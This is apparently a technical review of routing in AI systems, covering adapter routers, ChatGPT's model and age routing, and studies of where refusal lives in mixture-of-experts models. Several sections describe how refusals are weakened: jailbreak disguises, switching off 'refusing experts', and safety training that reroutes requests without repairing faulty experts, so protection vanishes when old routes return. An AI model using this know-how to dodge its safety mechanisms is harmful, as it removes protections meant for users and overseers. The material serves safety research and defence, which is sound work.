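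When the cue words were missing, the router mostly fell back on the base model. Shekar and Krishnan defend this behaviour on the grounds that someone who asks who studied under the painter Caspar David Friedrich wants a name, not a database query. This defence doesn't work for a safety module, because people can need one without using any of its vocabulary. Someone planning a poisoning, for example, has a good reason not to mention poison. If the router then falls back on the base model, the safety module never acts.

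Shekar and Krishnan also suggest that operators count how often an adapter's keywords occur in a sample of real queries before deployment. None of the queries contained a keyword in the two sets where routing failed, while at least 85% did in each of the other four.

### When the right adapter is missing

If no adapter fits a request, the router has no correct choice, so researchers measure how well the model does the task instead of how often the router chooses correctly. Dhasade and colleagues used 48 adapters, each trained for one language task, such as translation, sentiment analysis or reading comprehension. They expressed the routed model's score on each task as a percentage of the score of that task's own adapter. To simulate an unseen task, they removed its adapter and the examples that the router uses to recognise it.

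| Llama 2 model and routing method | Known tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, one adapter | 99.0% | 81.8% |
| 7 billion parameters, three adapters blended | 101.2% | 88.4% |
| 13 billion parameters, one adapter | 95.2% | 78.3% |
| 13 billion parameters, three adapters blended | 98.8% | 86.8% |

With a single adapter, both models' performance dropped by about 17 points on unseen tasks. Blending recovered part of the loss, since a blend doesn't depend on one choice being right. When the researchers put back the examples but not the adapter, the smaller model's blended score rose from 88.4% to 92.7%. So part of the loss came from choosing poorly among the remaining adapters rather than from the missing adapter.

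The effect varied greatly between tasks. Using one adapter at a time, the smaller model scored 90 on sentiment analysis with or without the task's own adapter, probably because the pool still included adapters for similar sentiment tasks. On reading comprehension that requires common sense, its score fell from 59 to 19 when the task's own adapter was unavailable.

*LoRAWeaver* (D Souza, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker results on the same 48 tasks. Its router passes the query through every adapter and checks whether each one shifts the model's activations in the direction it usually does on its own training examples. The smaller Llama 2 model averaged 58.2 with each task's own adapter, 50.2 when the router chose from all 48, and 47.7 when the right adapter was missing. Most of the loss therefore occurred even when the right adapter was available. Some of that loss may come from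 blending, because this router also combines three adapters.

A mismatched adapter can make a model perform worse than it would with no adapter. D Souza and colleagues compared seven routing methods on a set of hard reasoning tasks for which the pool had no adapter. Five of the seven lowered the score of the smaller of two models, which was 39.3% without an adapter, and the worst lowered it to 36.2%. But all seven raised the same model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, by at least 12 points, and most of them improved the larger model's score on the reasoning tasks.

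Shekar and Krishnan saw a bigger loss on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that none of their adapters had trained on. A small Qwen model scored 33.8% alone and 13.1% with routing. The router sent 168 of the 198 questions to an adapter that writes long explanations, which often lacked a final answer in the format the scoring program required. With a newer Qwen model, routing made no difference.

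All these results concern skill at tasks, not values. They help estimate r in the formula, the chance that a router picks a given module, but they are of little use for estimating f, the chance that a wrong module then gives a harmful answer. D Souza and colleagues warn that choosing the wrong adapter can amplify biases and errors, but they did not measure this, so the 30% in the illustration is still a guess.

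### Products that switch between models

Several companies already route requests by topic or by user. Their routers choose between whole models or sets of rules, not between value modules inside one model, but they can fail in similar ways.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began using a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router bases its choice on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps training the router on signals such as when users switch models by hand, which responses they prefer, and whether answers are correct.

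GPT-5's router broke down on launch day. As a result, GPT-5 "seemed way dumber," OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). The programmer Willison (2025) published a longer extract, in which Altman promises to adjust the router's decision boundary and make it clearer which model is answering.

People noticed this fault because the answers got worse. A similar fault in a system of value modules could leave the base model running without its safety module, and its answers to ordinary questions might look the same as before. Training on user feedback might not help, because a person who wanted a harmful answer and got one has no reason to switch models or rate the answer poorly.

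In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that ChatGPT's router would soon start sending some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI said its reasoning models apply safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. Later that month, after strong reactions from users of GPT-4o, an older model, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, confirmed that tests had begun, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). The system routes each message separately and switches models only temporarily, and ChatGPT names the active model if the user asks.

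Routing every message separately gives the router many chances to choose wrongly. If it were right 95% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would make at least one mistake in about 64% of 20-message conversations. Real mistakes are probably not independent, because a router that misses one veiled sign of distress is likely to miss the next. The same number of mistakes would then be concentrated in fewer conversations.

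A message can also look harmless to a system that has no record of what the user said earlier. OpenAI addresses this with safety summaries, which are short notes on that history. A specially trained model writes the notes. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

Anthropic has used routing to limit access to its more capable models. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. A legitimate user whose request triggers the safeguard by mistake can still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one. This is less harmful than a wrongful refusal, so a company can make the router more sensitive. But missing a dangerous request is as harmful as ever, because the request goes to the stronger model.

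### Routing by age in ChatGPT

To route by age, ChatGPT has to infer the user's age, which may never come up in the conversation. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. It uses the age of the account, the times of day the person is active, usage patterns and the person's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics the person discusses. If the model predicts that the user is under 18, ChatGPT restricts content such as graphic violence and sexual role play.

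Since August 2026 these protections have been part of a teen version of ChatGPT, which isn't a separate model. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that people enter it automatically if they state an age from 13 to 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes the teen version as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features.

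The help page says age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rates. In March 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cited a Wall Street Journal report that the system had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. The same report put the number of users under 18 at about 100 million a week. If that rate applied to all of them, about 12 million minors would have been using the adult version.

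*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes a test by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the family media organisation Common Sense Media. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults, writing about starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. None of the accounts switched to the teen version. The testers then wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT mentioned that age in a reply, but the system that selects the rules still treated the accounts as adult.

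A week may be too short to test a system that relies partly on long-term patterns, and OpenAI says on its help page that predictions can change over time. Fowler replies that seven days is a long time for a child to go without the protections.

Correct routing didn't guarantee good answers either. The institute ran the same prompts on teenagers' accounts before and after the teen version launched. On prompts that clinical reviewers had marked as calling for a crisis resource, the share of responses that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. Referrals to a specific medical or mental-health professional fell from 68% to 58%, although ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. Other changes that OpenAI may have made to ChatGPT in the same weeks could also have affected these results. Even so, the right module can evidently fail far more often than the 1% in the illustration.

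### A cautious default

If a router's choice is uncertain, the system can apply its strictest rules. OpenAI does this with age. In an early statement of its plans, it acknowledged that even the most advanced systems will sometimes have difficulty predicting age, and said ChatGPT would default to the under-18 version when a user's age was in doubt.

The system sometimes restricts adults by mistake. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from adults who were placed in the teen version. Many were less annoyed by the extra step than by having to give up more personal information to prove their age. They can do this by submitting a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. OpenAI says that Persona deletes these within seven days of verification and that OpenAI never receives them.

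When most users are adults, even a low error rate among them can affect a lot of people. Suppose ChatGPT has 900 million adult users and 100 million younger ones, and that it treats 12% of the minors as adults and 5% of the adults as minors (the 5% is an invented figure). The teen version would then have 88 million minors and 45 million adults, so about a third of its users would be adults.

A default also doesn't prevent confident mistakes, because a system that classifies a 13-year-old as an adult with high confidence won't apply it. Teenagers are unlikely to correct this error, since they usually have no reason to complain about getting the adult version. Adults who get the teen version do have a reason, so a company that relied on complaints to tune its router would hear mostly from them and might end up misclassifying more teenagers as adults.

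### Abstaining when unsure

Instead of choosing a module, a router can abstain. The system might then use the base model alone, ask the user a question, or hand the request to a slower procedure. Shekar and Krishnan built a version of the last option. Their system measures how uncertain the base model is about the first 16 tokens of its answer, using the average entropy

H = (1/16) Σ_t [ −Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v) ]

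where p_t(v) is the probability that the model gives to token v at position t. H is close to zero if the model strongly favours one token at every step. Below 0.8, the system sends the request to a single adapter. Above 1.5, the base model stays in control and consults adapters step by step, treating their answers as information to work with. Between the two thresholds, the system starts with one adapter, and the base model can switch to the slower procedure.

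On the GPQA questions that no adapter covered, the slower procedure recovered most of the accuracy that routing had lost. It scored 32.5% on 80 of them, compared with 33.8% for the base model and 13.1% for simple routing on the full set. But in a ten-prompt test it took about two and a half times as long as simple routing. On 100 exam questions in subjects that the adapters covered, it scored 58%, compared with 62% for simple routing.

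Entropy is a doubtful guide to when a value module is needed. It measures the uncertainty in the model's predictions about what to write, which can be low even when the subject is the lethal dose of a common painkiller. The nurse's question would probably produce low entropy, so the system would send it straight to one adapter, whether or not that adapter was suitable.

Abstaining reduces failures only if the fallback is good enough. If the router in the first illustration abstained on 10% of requests, including four-fifths of those it would have misrouted, the other 90% would contribute 1.19 percentage points of failures. To bring the total below 2.45%, the fallback would have to fail on fewer than about 12.6% of the requests it receives. Asking the user for more information could meet that standard with honest people, but someone who means harm can lie. Falling back on the base model meets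 it only if that model's own training covers the request.

Blending modules is another way to hedge against a wrong choice, and Dhasade and colleagues found that it clearly improved performance on unseen tasks. It is riskier for value modules, because blending can weaken the caution one module supplies.

### Rules that apply on every route

A developer can also keep some rules outside the modules, so that they apply whichever module the router picks. This mainly lowers the failure rate of the wrong module. If shared rules cut that rate from 30% to 5% in the illustration, the average failure rate would fall from 2.45% to 1.2%. The failure rate for a person who controls the route would also drop to 5%, which a more accurate router could not achieve.

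OpenAI has done something similar for users in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how, by October, the company had retrained ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 mental-health experts, to recognise distress, calm a conversation down and guide people towards professional care. Responses that fell short of the desired behaviour became 65% to 80% less common. If the safety router misses a distressed person, the default model should now respond better than before.

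Training a model to follow rules on every input brings back the alignment tax, as happened with the always-on adapter in the *CLEAR* tests. A filter outside the model avoids this, but any flaw in it affects every route.

Shared rules also can't vary with the user. A filter on doses like the one in *Aletheia* would block a poisoner whom the router had sent to the medical module, but it would also block every nurse. Such rules work best for requests that no operator would want to allow, such as help with making a nerve agent. If the right answer depends on someone's age, job or country, a shared rule strict enough to catch the router's mistakes will also override the modules when the router has chosen correctly.

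## Do mixture-of-experts models keep safety in particular experts?

Training could put a mixture-of-experts model's values in particular experts, even though nobody assigns them there. If a few experts produced most of the model's refusals, they would be value modules in practice, and the model's router would determine for each token whether they were active.

Two studies seem to conflict on whether mixture-of-experts models keep safety in particular experts. *SAFEx* (Lai, Liao and colleagues, 2025) found that switching off a handful of experts made several models refuse much less often. Zhang and colleagues found that routers choose experts by the topic of a request, and that the choice hardly changes with whether the model refuses it.

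The answer affects how developers can check a model. If harmful requests normally go to special refusal experts, developers could catch misrouted requests by monitoring the router. If refusal happens inside the experts that handle the topic anyway, the routing can look normal while the model gives a harmful answer.

### Finding experts that respond to harmful requests

Lai and colleagues collected harmful requests on subjects such as fraud and other illegal activities. They made a second set by applying jailbreaks to the same requests, which means disguising them so that a model is more likely to answer. A third set contained harmless requests. For each set, they recorded which experts the router selected as the model processed the text. An expert's activity on a set X is the share of tokens that the router sends to it:

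p(e | X) = (tokens sent to expert e) / (all tokens)

This share depends on which prompts happen to be in the set. If many of them concern fraud, an expert that mainly handles financial terms could look like a safety expert. The researchers therefore drew several random samples from each set, listed the N most active experts in each sample, and kept only the experts that appeared on every list:

E_top = E₁ ∩ E₂ ∩ … ∩ E_K

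where E₁ is the list from the first sample and K is the number of samples. They adapted this from stability selection, a statistical technique for finding variables whose importance doesn't depend on one particular sample.

This gave a stable list for each set of prompts. Comparing two of the lists produced two groups of experts:

detecting experts = (plain harmful list) ∩ (jailbroken list)

refusing experts = (plain harmful list) − (jailbroken list)

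Experts on both lists are active whether or not the harmful request is disguised, so Lai and colleagues infer that they recognise harmful content. Experts on the list for plain requests but not the one for jailbroken requests are active mainly when the model refuses, so the researchers infer that they produce the refusal.

Neither formula uses the list for harmless requests. This is a weakness because Lai and colleagues also report that harmless requests activated experts in a similar pattern to plain harmful ones, so some of the "detecting" experts may activate for every kind of request. Another problem with the second formula is that a jailbreak changes the wording of a request and sometimes its whole setting, so an expert may drop off the list because the text is different, regardless of how the model responds.

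The researchers tested the detecting group with linear probes, which are simple classifiers. Each probe classified prompts as harmful or harmless using only one expert's output, averaged over the prompt. Probes on the detecting experts consistently did better than probes on five experts picked at random from nearby positions.

So the outputs of these experts contain information about harmfulness, but a probe can detect information that the model never uses. Harmful and harmless prompts also tend to concern different subjects, so a probe could do well just by recognising the subject. The random experts were neighbours of the detecting ones but may have been less active, which could explain some of the gap.

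### Switching off 12 experts

Lai and colleagues switched off the experts in the refusing group and measured how often the model still refused plain harmful requests. Their main example is Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. According to the published version of *SAFEx*, it has 48 layers with 128 experts each and uses 8 experts per token in each layer. The refusing group contained 12 of the model's 6,144 experts.

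Lai and colleagues describe the result as a 22% reduction in the refusal rate. The rate fell from 93.6% to 71.6%, a drop of 22 percentage points, or about 23.5% of the original refusals. The other models' refusal rates fell by a similar amount. The totals in this table exclude shared experts.

| Model | Experts switched off | Refusals before | Refusals after | Refusals of jailbroken requests, all experts on |
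|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 of 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat | 5 of 1,440 | 87.4% | 65.0% | 52.0% |
| deepseek-moe-16b-chat | 5 of 1,728 | 85.2% | 64.4% | 52.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 2 of 256 | 70.8% | 51.2% | 47.0% |

Disabling 12 experts in Qwen3, just 0.2% of the total, removed nearly a quarter of its refusals. Most refusals remained, so most of the behaviour either depends on other parts of the model or has a backup. Jailbreaks reduced refusals by more than twice as much in the same model, so they do more than bypass these 12 experts.

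The comparison lacks an obvious control, switching off 12 other experts that are just as active. Removing active experts could disturb a model in many ways, and garbled replies may have replaced some of the refusals. Another result in the paper partly fills this gap. Choosing experts without the repeated sampling gave a group of 15, and switching those off lowered refusals by only 7 points, so it does matter which experts are removed. The published version also reports that small LoRA updates aimed at the refusing group made the model better at refusing adversarial prompts, which is further evidence that these experts influence refusals.

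Lai and colleagues go further and argue that mixture-of-experts models are more fragile than dense ones. Jailbreaks cut refusals by 48.4 points in Qwen3-30B-A3B but by only 27.8 in Qwen3-32B, a dense model from the same family. However, the dense model applies about 32 billion parameters to every token, while the mixture-of-experts model applies only 3.3 billion, so the difference could come from the amount of computation rather than the use of experts.

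### Does refusing change the route?

Zhang and colleagues compared how a model routes two texts. One of their measures is overlap. For each text, they add up each expert's routing weight and list the eight experts with the most weight in each layer. They then count how many experts are on both texts' lists and average the count over all layers. The result is between 0 and 8, where 8 means that the same eight experts have the most weight for both texts in every layer.

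The other measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which shows how far two probability distributions are from their average and is zero if they are identical:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½(P + Q)

P and Q are the router's shares across all experts at the same position in the two texts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another.

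In their best-controlled test, the researchers kept the harmful prompt the same and changed only the answer. For each prompt, they took one refusal and one compliant answer. They fed each answer to the model token by token (teacher forcing), so the model processed text it might not have written itself. For comparison, they took refusals of two different harmful prompts.

| Model | Top-8 experts shared: refusing and complying, same prompt | Top-8 experts shared: two refusals, different prompts | Divergence: same prompt | Divergence: different prompts |
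|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss | 7.92 | 5.34 | 0.043 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.18 | 6.71 | 0.014 | 0.349 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7.84 | 5.79 | 0.005 | 0.031 |

If refusals had their own route, two refusals should share more experts than a refusal and a compliant answer do. In all three models, they shared fewer. Qwen3 had only a small difference in overlap, but the largest difference in divergence of the three. Refusals of different prompts in Qwen3 apparently use mostly the same leading experts, but with different weights or at different points in the text.

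Another test used harmless coding and translation tasks, with and without an opening instruction that induces a refusal. Routing changed little with the instruction and much more with the task. Coding tasks with and without the instruction shared 7.04 of the top 8 experts, and translation tasks shared 7.68, but coding and translation tasks that both had the instruction shared only 2.93. The routing divergence was 0.010 for coding and 0.035 for translation when only the instruction changed, and 0.338 when the task changed.

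This comparison favours topic because adding an instruction leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, whereas a coding task and a translation task share few words. The researchers also measured routing only over the prompt, so the result is weak evidence about which experts are active while the model writes a refusal.

In the last test, Zhang and colleagues tried to separate harmful intent from topic. They wrote seven pairs of prompts, each with a harmful and a harmless prompt of nearly the same structure. In one pair, the harmful prompt was about how to steal someone's identity and the harmless one was about how to get a legal identity. The average divergence within these pairs was 0.10, compared with 0.24 for random pairs of harmful prompts and 0.23 for random pairs of harmless ones.

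Zhang and colleagues call the divergence within the matched pairs modest, but it is more than 40% of the divergence between unrelated prompts. Some of it must come from the changed words, and some pairs differ in more than intent. For example, one pair replaces a plan to break up a marriage with advice on courtship. Seven pairs are too few to determine how much of the 0.10 divergence is due to intent.

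*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) gives another reason for caution about both prompt-based tests. It reports that the experts a model uses on a prompt do not predict the experts it uses while answering. Prompts with quite different meanings can activate nearly the same experts, then different ones once the model starts to write. The test with a fixed harmful prompt avoids this problem because it measures routing over the answers. But the model did not choose the compliant answer, and it may still have been disposed to refuse while processing it.

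### Can both findings be right?

The two results are compatible if the router selects experts by the topic of a request and some of those experts also help produce refusals. On this account, a question about a lethal dose activates experts for drugs and quantities. Those experts, perhaps together with other parts of the model, produce either the figure or a refusal. Switching some of them off would then weaken refusals, even though the router did not select them for safety.

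The mathematics of routing allows this. As Wang and colleagues stress, a router is a linear map. It multiplies the token's internal representation x by a matrix P to get a score for each expert. They prove that similar representations must therefore get similar scores. The converse doesn't hold, because two quite different representations can also get the same scores. If harmful intent adds some vector δ to the representation, and Pδ = 0, then

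P(x + δ) = Px

so the router selects the same experts with the same weights. Each expert nevertheless receives x + δ instead of x, and may produce a different output.

A model could represent harmful intent without changing which experts a token is routed to. Mixtral represents each token with 4,096 numbers and has 8 experts per layer, so the router's scores can depend on at most 8 independent directions. A change along any of the other 4,088 has no effect on routing in that layer. This doesn't show that models do represent intent this way, and the divergence of 0.10 between matched prompts suggests that some information about intent may reach the router.

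The overlap figures are also compatible with the refusing experts that Lai and colleagues found. Suppose that all 12 refusing experts in Qwen3 were among the top 8 in their layers when the model refused, and that none of them were when it complied. Across 48 layers, this would lower the average overlap by 12/48, from 8 to 7.75. Zhang and colleagues measured 7.18 in a later version of the same model, which means about 39 places on the top-8 lists changed between refusing and complying. Those changes could easily include 12 experts that truly specialize in refusal. In GPT-oss, which has 24 layers, an overlap of 7.92 allows only about two such changes, so 12 refusal experts would be much harder to reconcile with that figure.

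The evidence from Zhang and colleagues is strong against the idea that refusals take a separate route through the whole network, but much weaker against the idea that a few specialized experts work alongside the usual ones. *SafeMoE*, a method for keeping models safe during fine-tuning, is based on the premise that routers send harmful inputs to safety-critical experts, and the overlap figures for Qwen3 don't rule that out.

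Routing counts from another model are consistent with this. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) compared how often Mixtral used each of its 256 experts on harmful and harmless prompts. Mixtral used 216 experts about equally on both, 18 noticeably more on harmful prompts and 22 noticeably more on harmless ones. The study had only ten prompts in each group, so the differences for those 40 experts could reflect the subjects of the prompts. Siddiky also set the thresholds by hand after inspecting the scores.

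A typical expert also handles a mix of loosely related subjects rather than a single topic. *RouterInterp* used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many narrow features, such as a particular subject or grammatical construction. For each expert, it took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose that expert and grouped them by meaning. If each expert had a single subject, all 20 would fall into one group. In gpt-oss-20b they fell into 11.3 groups on average, compared with about 16.6 for a random assignment.

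The same paper offers two explanations. First, subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Second, developers train routers to spread tokens evenly over the experts, so if each batch of training text covers few subjects, the router has to divide each subject among many experts. Either way, an expert that helps produce refusals probably has other functions too.

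### What each method would miss

The repeated sampling in *SAFEx* finds experts that are active across the whole mix of harmful requests. It would discard an expert that produced refusals on only one topic, because that expert would probably not be on the list in every sample. So if the router picks different refusal experts for different topics, this method finds only the experts that the topics share. This could be one reason the model still refused so many requests when the group was turned off.

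It would also miss experts that can substitute for each other, because if either of two experts can produce a refusal, switching off one may change nothing. A method that counts how often experts are active also misses anything outside the experts. Attention, the part of each layer that combines information from different tokens, processes every token regardless of which experts the router chooses.

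The tests by Zhang and colleagues have nearly the opposite weaknesses. They compare routing as a whole, so they can easily miss a few experts, especially any that matter only for the few tokens where an answer turns towards refusal. They also measure which experts process each token, not what those experts do to it. Zhang and colleagues infer that refusal may reside in the experts that the topic selects, but routing would look just as stable if refusal came from attention, from shared experts or from small contributions across the whole model.

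Some evidence suggests that refusal comes from more than one place in these models. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, studied three open-weight models and found that individual experts carry a substantial part of the refusal signal, while another part lies outside the experts. The outside part seemed to grow when a system prompt told the model to be safe. They suggest that experts may store refusals learned in training while attention applies the instructions in the prompt, though they did not test attention separately. If they are right, an operator's rule about drug doses would act mostly through attention, which has no router.

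Marbut and colleagues also found that differences in routing did not reliably identify the experts with the strongest refusal signal. Experts that stood out in the routing counts did better than randomly chosen ones only in GPT-oss. Even there, the router favours some experts only slightly. The four experts it picks for a token hold about 15% of the total routing probability on average, compared with the 12.5% that four of 32 experts would hold if the router spread probability evenly. Counting only the top expert makes the specialisation look much sharper than it is.

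Several studies have weakened refusals by interfering with selected experts or routes. They include *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety*, by Jiang, Huang and colleagues, and work by Zhang and colleagues, by Siddiky, and by Marbut and colleagues. The results show that these parts affect refusal, but not that refusal is stored only there.

A direct test would combine the two approaches. Researchers could compare how active the 12 experts in Qwen3 are when the model refuses a prompt and when it complies with the same one. If the experts specialise in refusal, their activity should fall when the model complies. If they are selected for the topic and also happen to carry refusals, it should stay about the same. Measuring refusals in each subject with these experts switched off would show whether refusals depend on them equally in every subject. These tests would also be worth repeating on much larger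 models. The largest models in these studies have fewer than 50 billion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has three times as many experts per layer as Qwen3.

### Topics whose experts learned little about refusing

If refusal does sit partly in the experts that a topic selects, a model's safety on that topic depends on what those experts learned. Suppose safety training included thousands of requests about explosives and almost none about tampering with medical devices. A harmful request about a device would go to the experts for that topic, but those experts may have had little training in refusal. This is a coverage gap, and it can occur even when a module is present and the router chooses correctly.

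Such a gap would be hard to detect from outside. The router's activity would look normal when monitored, and a test built from the same categories as the safety training would contain few requests on that topic. The model could also answer well, because the experts that handle the subject would be fully active. A misrouted request, by contrast, may go to experts less suited to it.

The gap may be smaller than this suggests. Attention and shared experts process every topic, so whatever they learned about refusing applies to medical devices too. The mixed bundles in *RouterInterp* are another reason, since an expert that learned to refuse on one subject may apply that learning to an unrelated subject it also handles. Wang and colleagues found that deeper layers can use almost the same experts for unrelated prompts, at least while the model reads them. An expert may still process two subjects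 differently, so none of this guarantees a refusal, but it makes it less likely that any one topic is completely without safety training.

Dense models can also have weak spots, since any model may learn to refuse on some subjects and fail to do so on others. A mixture of experts could add a physical reason for the weakness, because some of the weights that process a request may have had hardly any safety training. The studies of where refusal is located do not establish how often this happens. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) offers some support for this explanation, reporting that safety training can rely on experts that are already safe and leave others uncorrected.

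One response is to spread refusal over more experts. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MESA* that safety is concentrated in too few. Their method assigns it to additional experts, favouring those that can take it on with the least harm to the model's other abilities, and trains the router to activate them. They report good protection on several sets of harmful requests without making the model less helpful.

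If the topic largely determines which experts the router chooses, though, the number of experts that can refuse may matter less than which subjects they handle. Adding a hundred such experts would do little to prevent harmful answers about medical devices if the router rarely chose them for those requests. Developers would need to include harmful requests from many subjects in safety training, then separately test whether the model refuses harmful requests on subjects left out of that training.

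## Can safety training change the route and leave the faulty expert as it was?

Safety training may not repair a faulty expert, even when the training examples include requests that go to it. Suppose a request about tampering with a medical device goes to an expert that helps produce a harmful answer. Training can change that expert, or it can change the routing so that the request goes to an expert that already refuses. Both changes lower the training loss because both make the model refuse the training examples. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* calls the change in routing an alignment shortcut.

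The difference matters if the route changes again. Suppose the router sends a share g of such requests to a faulty expert, which gives a harmful answer to a share a of them. The rest go to an expert that always refuses. The share of requests that get a harmful answer is

h = g × a

In an invented example, g and a both start at 0.9, so h is 81%. Training could lower h to 9% either by repairing the expert, which reduces a to 0.1, or by rerouting, which reduces g to 0.1. But if unfamiliar wording or a later update raises g to 0.9 again, the rerouted model goes back to giving harmful answers 81% of the time, while the repaired model still gives them only 9% of the time.

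The router in a system of value modules is meant to send harmful requests to a part that refuses. This becomes a problem if developers take the refusals as proof that they have fixed the faulty expert, because the model's safety then depends on a route that nobody is checking.

In *GRIP*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) suggest why training might change the router rather than the experts. They study unlearning, which is training that aims to remove knowledge from a model. Each layer's router is a small matrix that controls access to all the experts, so a slight change to it can redirect many requests. The researchers found that the training signal was stronger for the routers' weights than for the experts'.

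### Restoring the original routes

*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* tested for the shortcut in OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters and 64 experts in each of its 16 layers. One version was trained with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, and another with RASA, the paper's method, which repairs selected experts.

The researchers disguised harmful requests using three published methods. They recorded which experts the original model used in each layer as it read each prompt. They then forced the trained models to use the same experts while reading that prompt, but not while writing their answers. The table shows the share of answers that another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, judged harmless.

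| Disguise | Original model | Full fine-tuning, own routes | Full fine-tuning, original routes | RASA, own routes | RASA, original routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Persuasion | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

When the original routes were restored, the fully fine-tuned model lost 38 to 46 points and RASA lost 4 to 6. Much of the improvement from full fine-tuning therefore depended on the new routes. A fully fine-tuned Mixtral in the same paper also lost about 40 points.

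But the fully fine-tuned model still did better than the original on every disguise. It kept about a quarter of its improvement on FlipAttack, two-fifths on Persuasion and half on DeepInception, so some repair did take place. The paper attributes this to the experts, but full fine-tuning also changes attention, and the model's own routing applied once it began to write. Either could explain part of the remaining improvement.

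Restoring the old routes might also disrupt the model in general. Full fine-tuning adjusts experts and routes together, so the new experts may work badly with the old routes even if no expert is faulty. This risk was smaller for RASA because it kept its routes close to the original ones. On disguised requests, its routing diverged from the original model's only a fifth to a ninth as much as the fully fine-tuned model's did. Restoring the old routes on harmless tasks as well would show how much of the drop comes from general disruption.

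Full fine-tuning also did not cut off the suspect experts, the ones the original model used more when a disguise worked. The fully fine-tuned model still used them at least 82% as often as before. If rerouting explains most of the drop, it must involve many small changes across the network, not just avoiding a few bad experts.

Studies of unlearning found a similar pattern earlier. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SEUF*, tracked which experts a model used for a subject as they trained it to forget that subject. The model gradually switched to other experts, which they call "fake unlearning". Freezing the routers' weights didn't prevent this, because a router's choice also depends on its input from earlier layers, which training was still changing.

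Zhu and colleagues ran their own version of the restoration test. After standard unlearning, a model answered 26% of questions about hazardous subjects correctly, which is close to guessing. When they forced it to use its original experts, it got 37% right. With their remedy, which limits how training can change the router, forcing the original experts raised the score only from 24% to 27%. Forcing the routes had a much smaller effect here than in the safety test, and changing the prompt alone recovered about as much knowledge.

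CuMA, which picks adapters by a user's profile, trains its router and adapters together, so its training could also improve a score by sending users to different adapters instead of correcting the faulty one. MOSAIC avoids this because it has no learned router.

### How RASA repairs experts

RASA starts with pairs of prompts that ask for the same harmful thing, one plainly and one in disguise. It keeps a pair only if the model refuses the plain version and answers the disguised one, and it checks this again in every round of training. For each expert it then computes

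Δ = P(active | disguised) − P(active | plain)

and selects the experts with the highest values, about 10% to 15% of each layer. Lai and colleagues had looked for experts that become less active when a disguise works, whereas RASA looks for those that become more active.

Training then alternates between two steps. In the first, RASA freezes the router and trains only the selected experts to refuse the disguised requests. In the second, it freezes the experts and trains the router to treat a disguised request like its plain version. The penalty for failing to do so is

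L_router = average over layers of KL(p_plain ‖ p_disguised)

where p_plain and p_disguised are the router's average shares across all experts for the two kinds of prompt.

The second step keeps disguised requests on familiar routes, so a new disguise is less likely to reach faulty experts that the first step did not select. It is also meant to stop harmless requests from drifting towards experts that now refuse, which can happen because repairing experts changes what later layers receive. In one OLMoE experiment, over-refusal doubled from 12% to 24% without the router step.

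With the router step alone, OLMoE gave harmless answers to only 18% of FlipAttack requests and 8% of DeepInception requests, which is worse than the original model. So putting a disguised request on roughly the same route as a plain one doesn't make the model refuse it. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that a model can refuse or comply while using nearly the same experts.

### Did the selected experts make the difference?

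The researchers restored the original weights of the selected experts in the OLMoE model trained with RASA, and the share of harmless answers fell from 100% to 31%. Restoring the same number of randomly chosen experts lowered it only to 92%. The researchers also copied the repaired experts into the original model, which raised its share of harmless answers from 10% to 74%.

Restoring random experts is a weak control because RASA trains only the experts it selects. Most of the random experts still had their original weights, so restoring them changed nothing. The drop to 31% is more informative about the router, because the model kept its retrained router and still lost most of its protection. The second test gives more direct evidence that the repaired experts can produce refusals without the new router.

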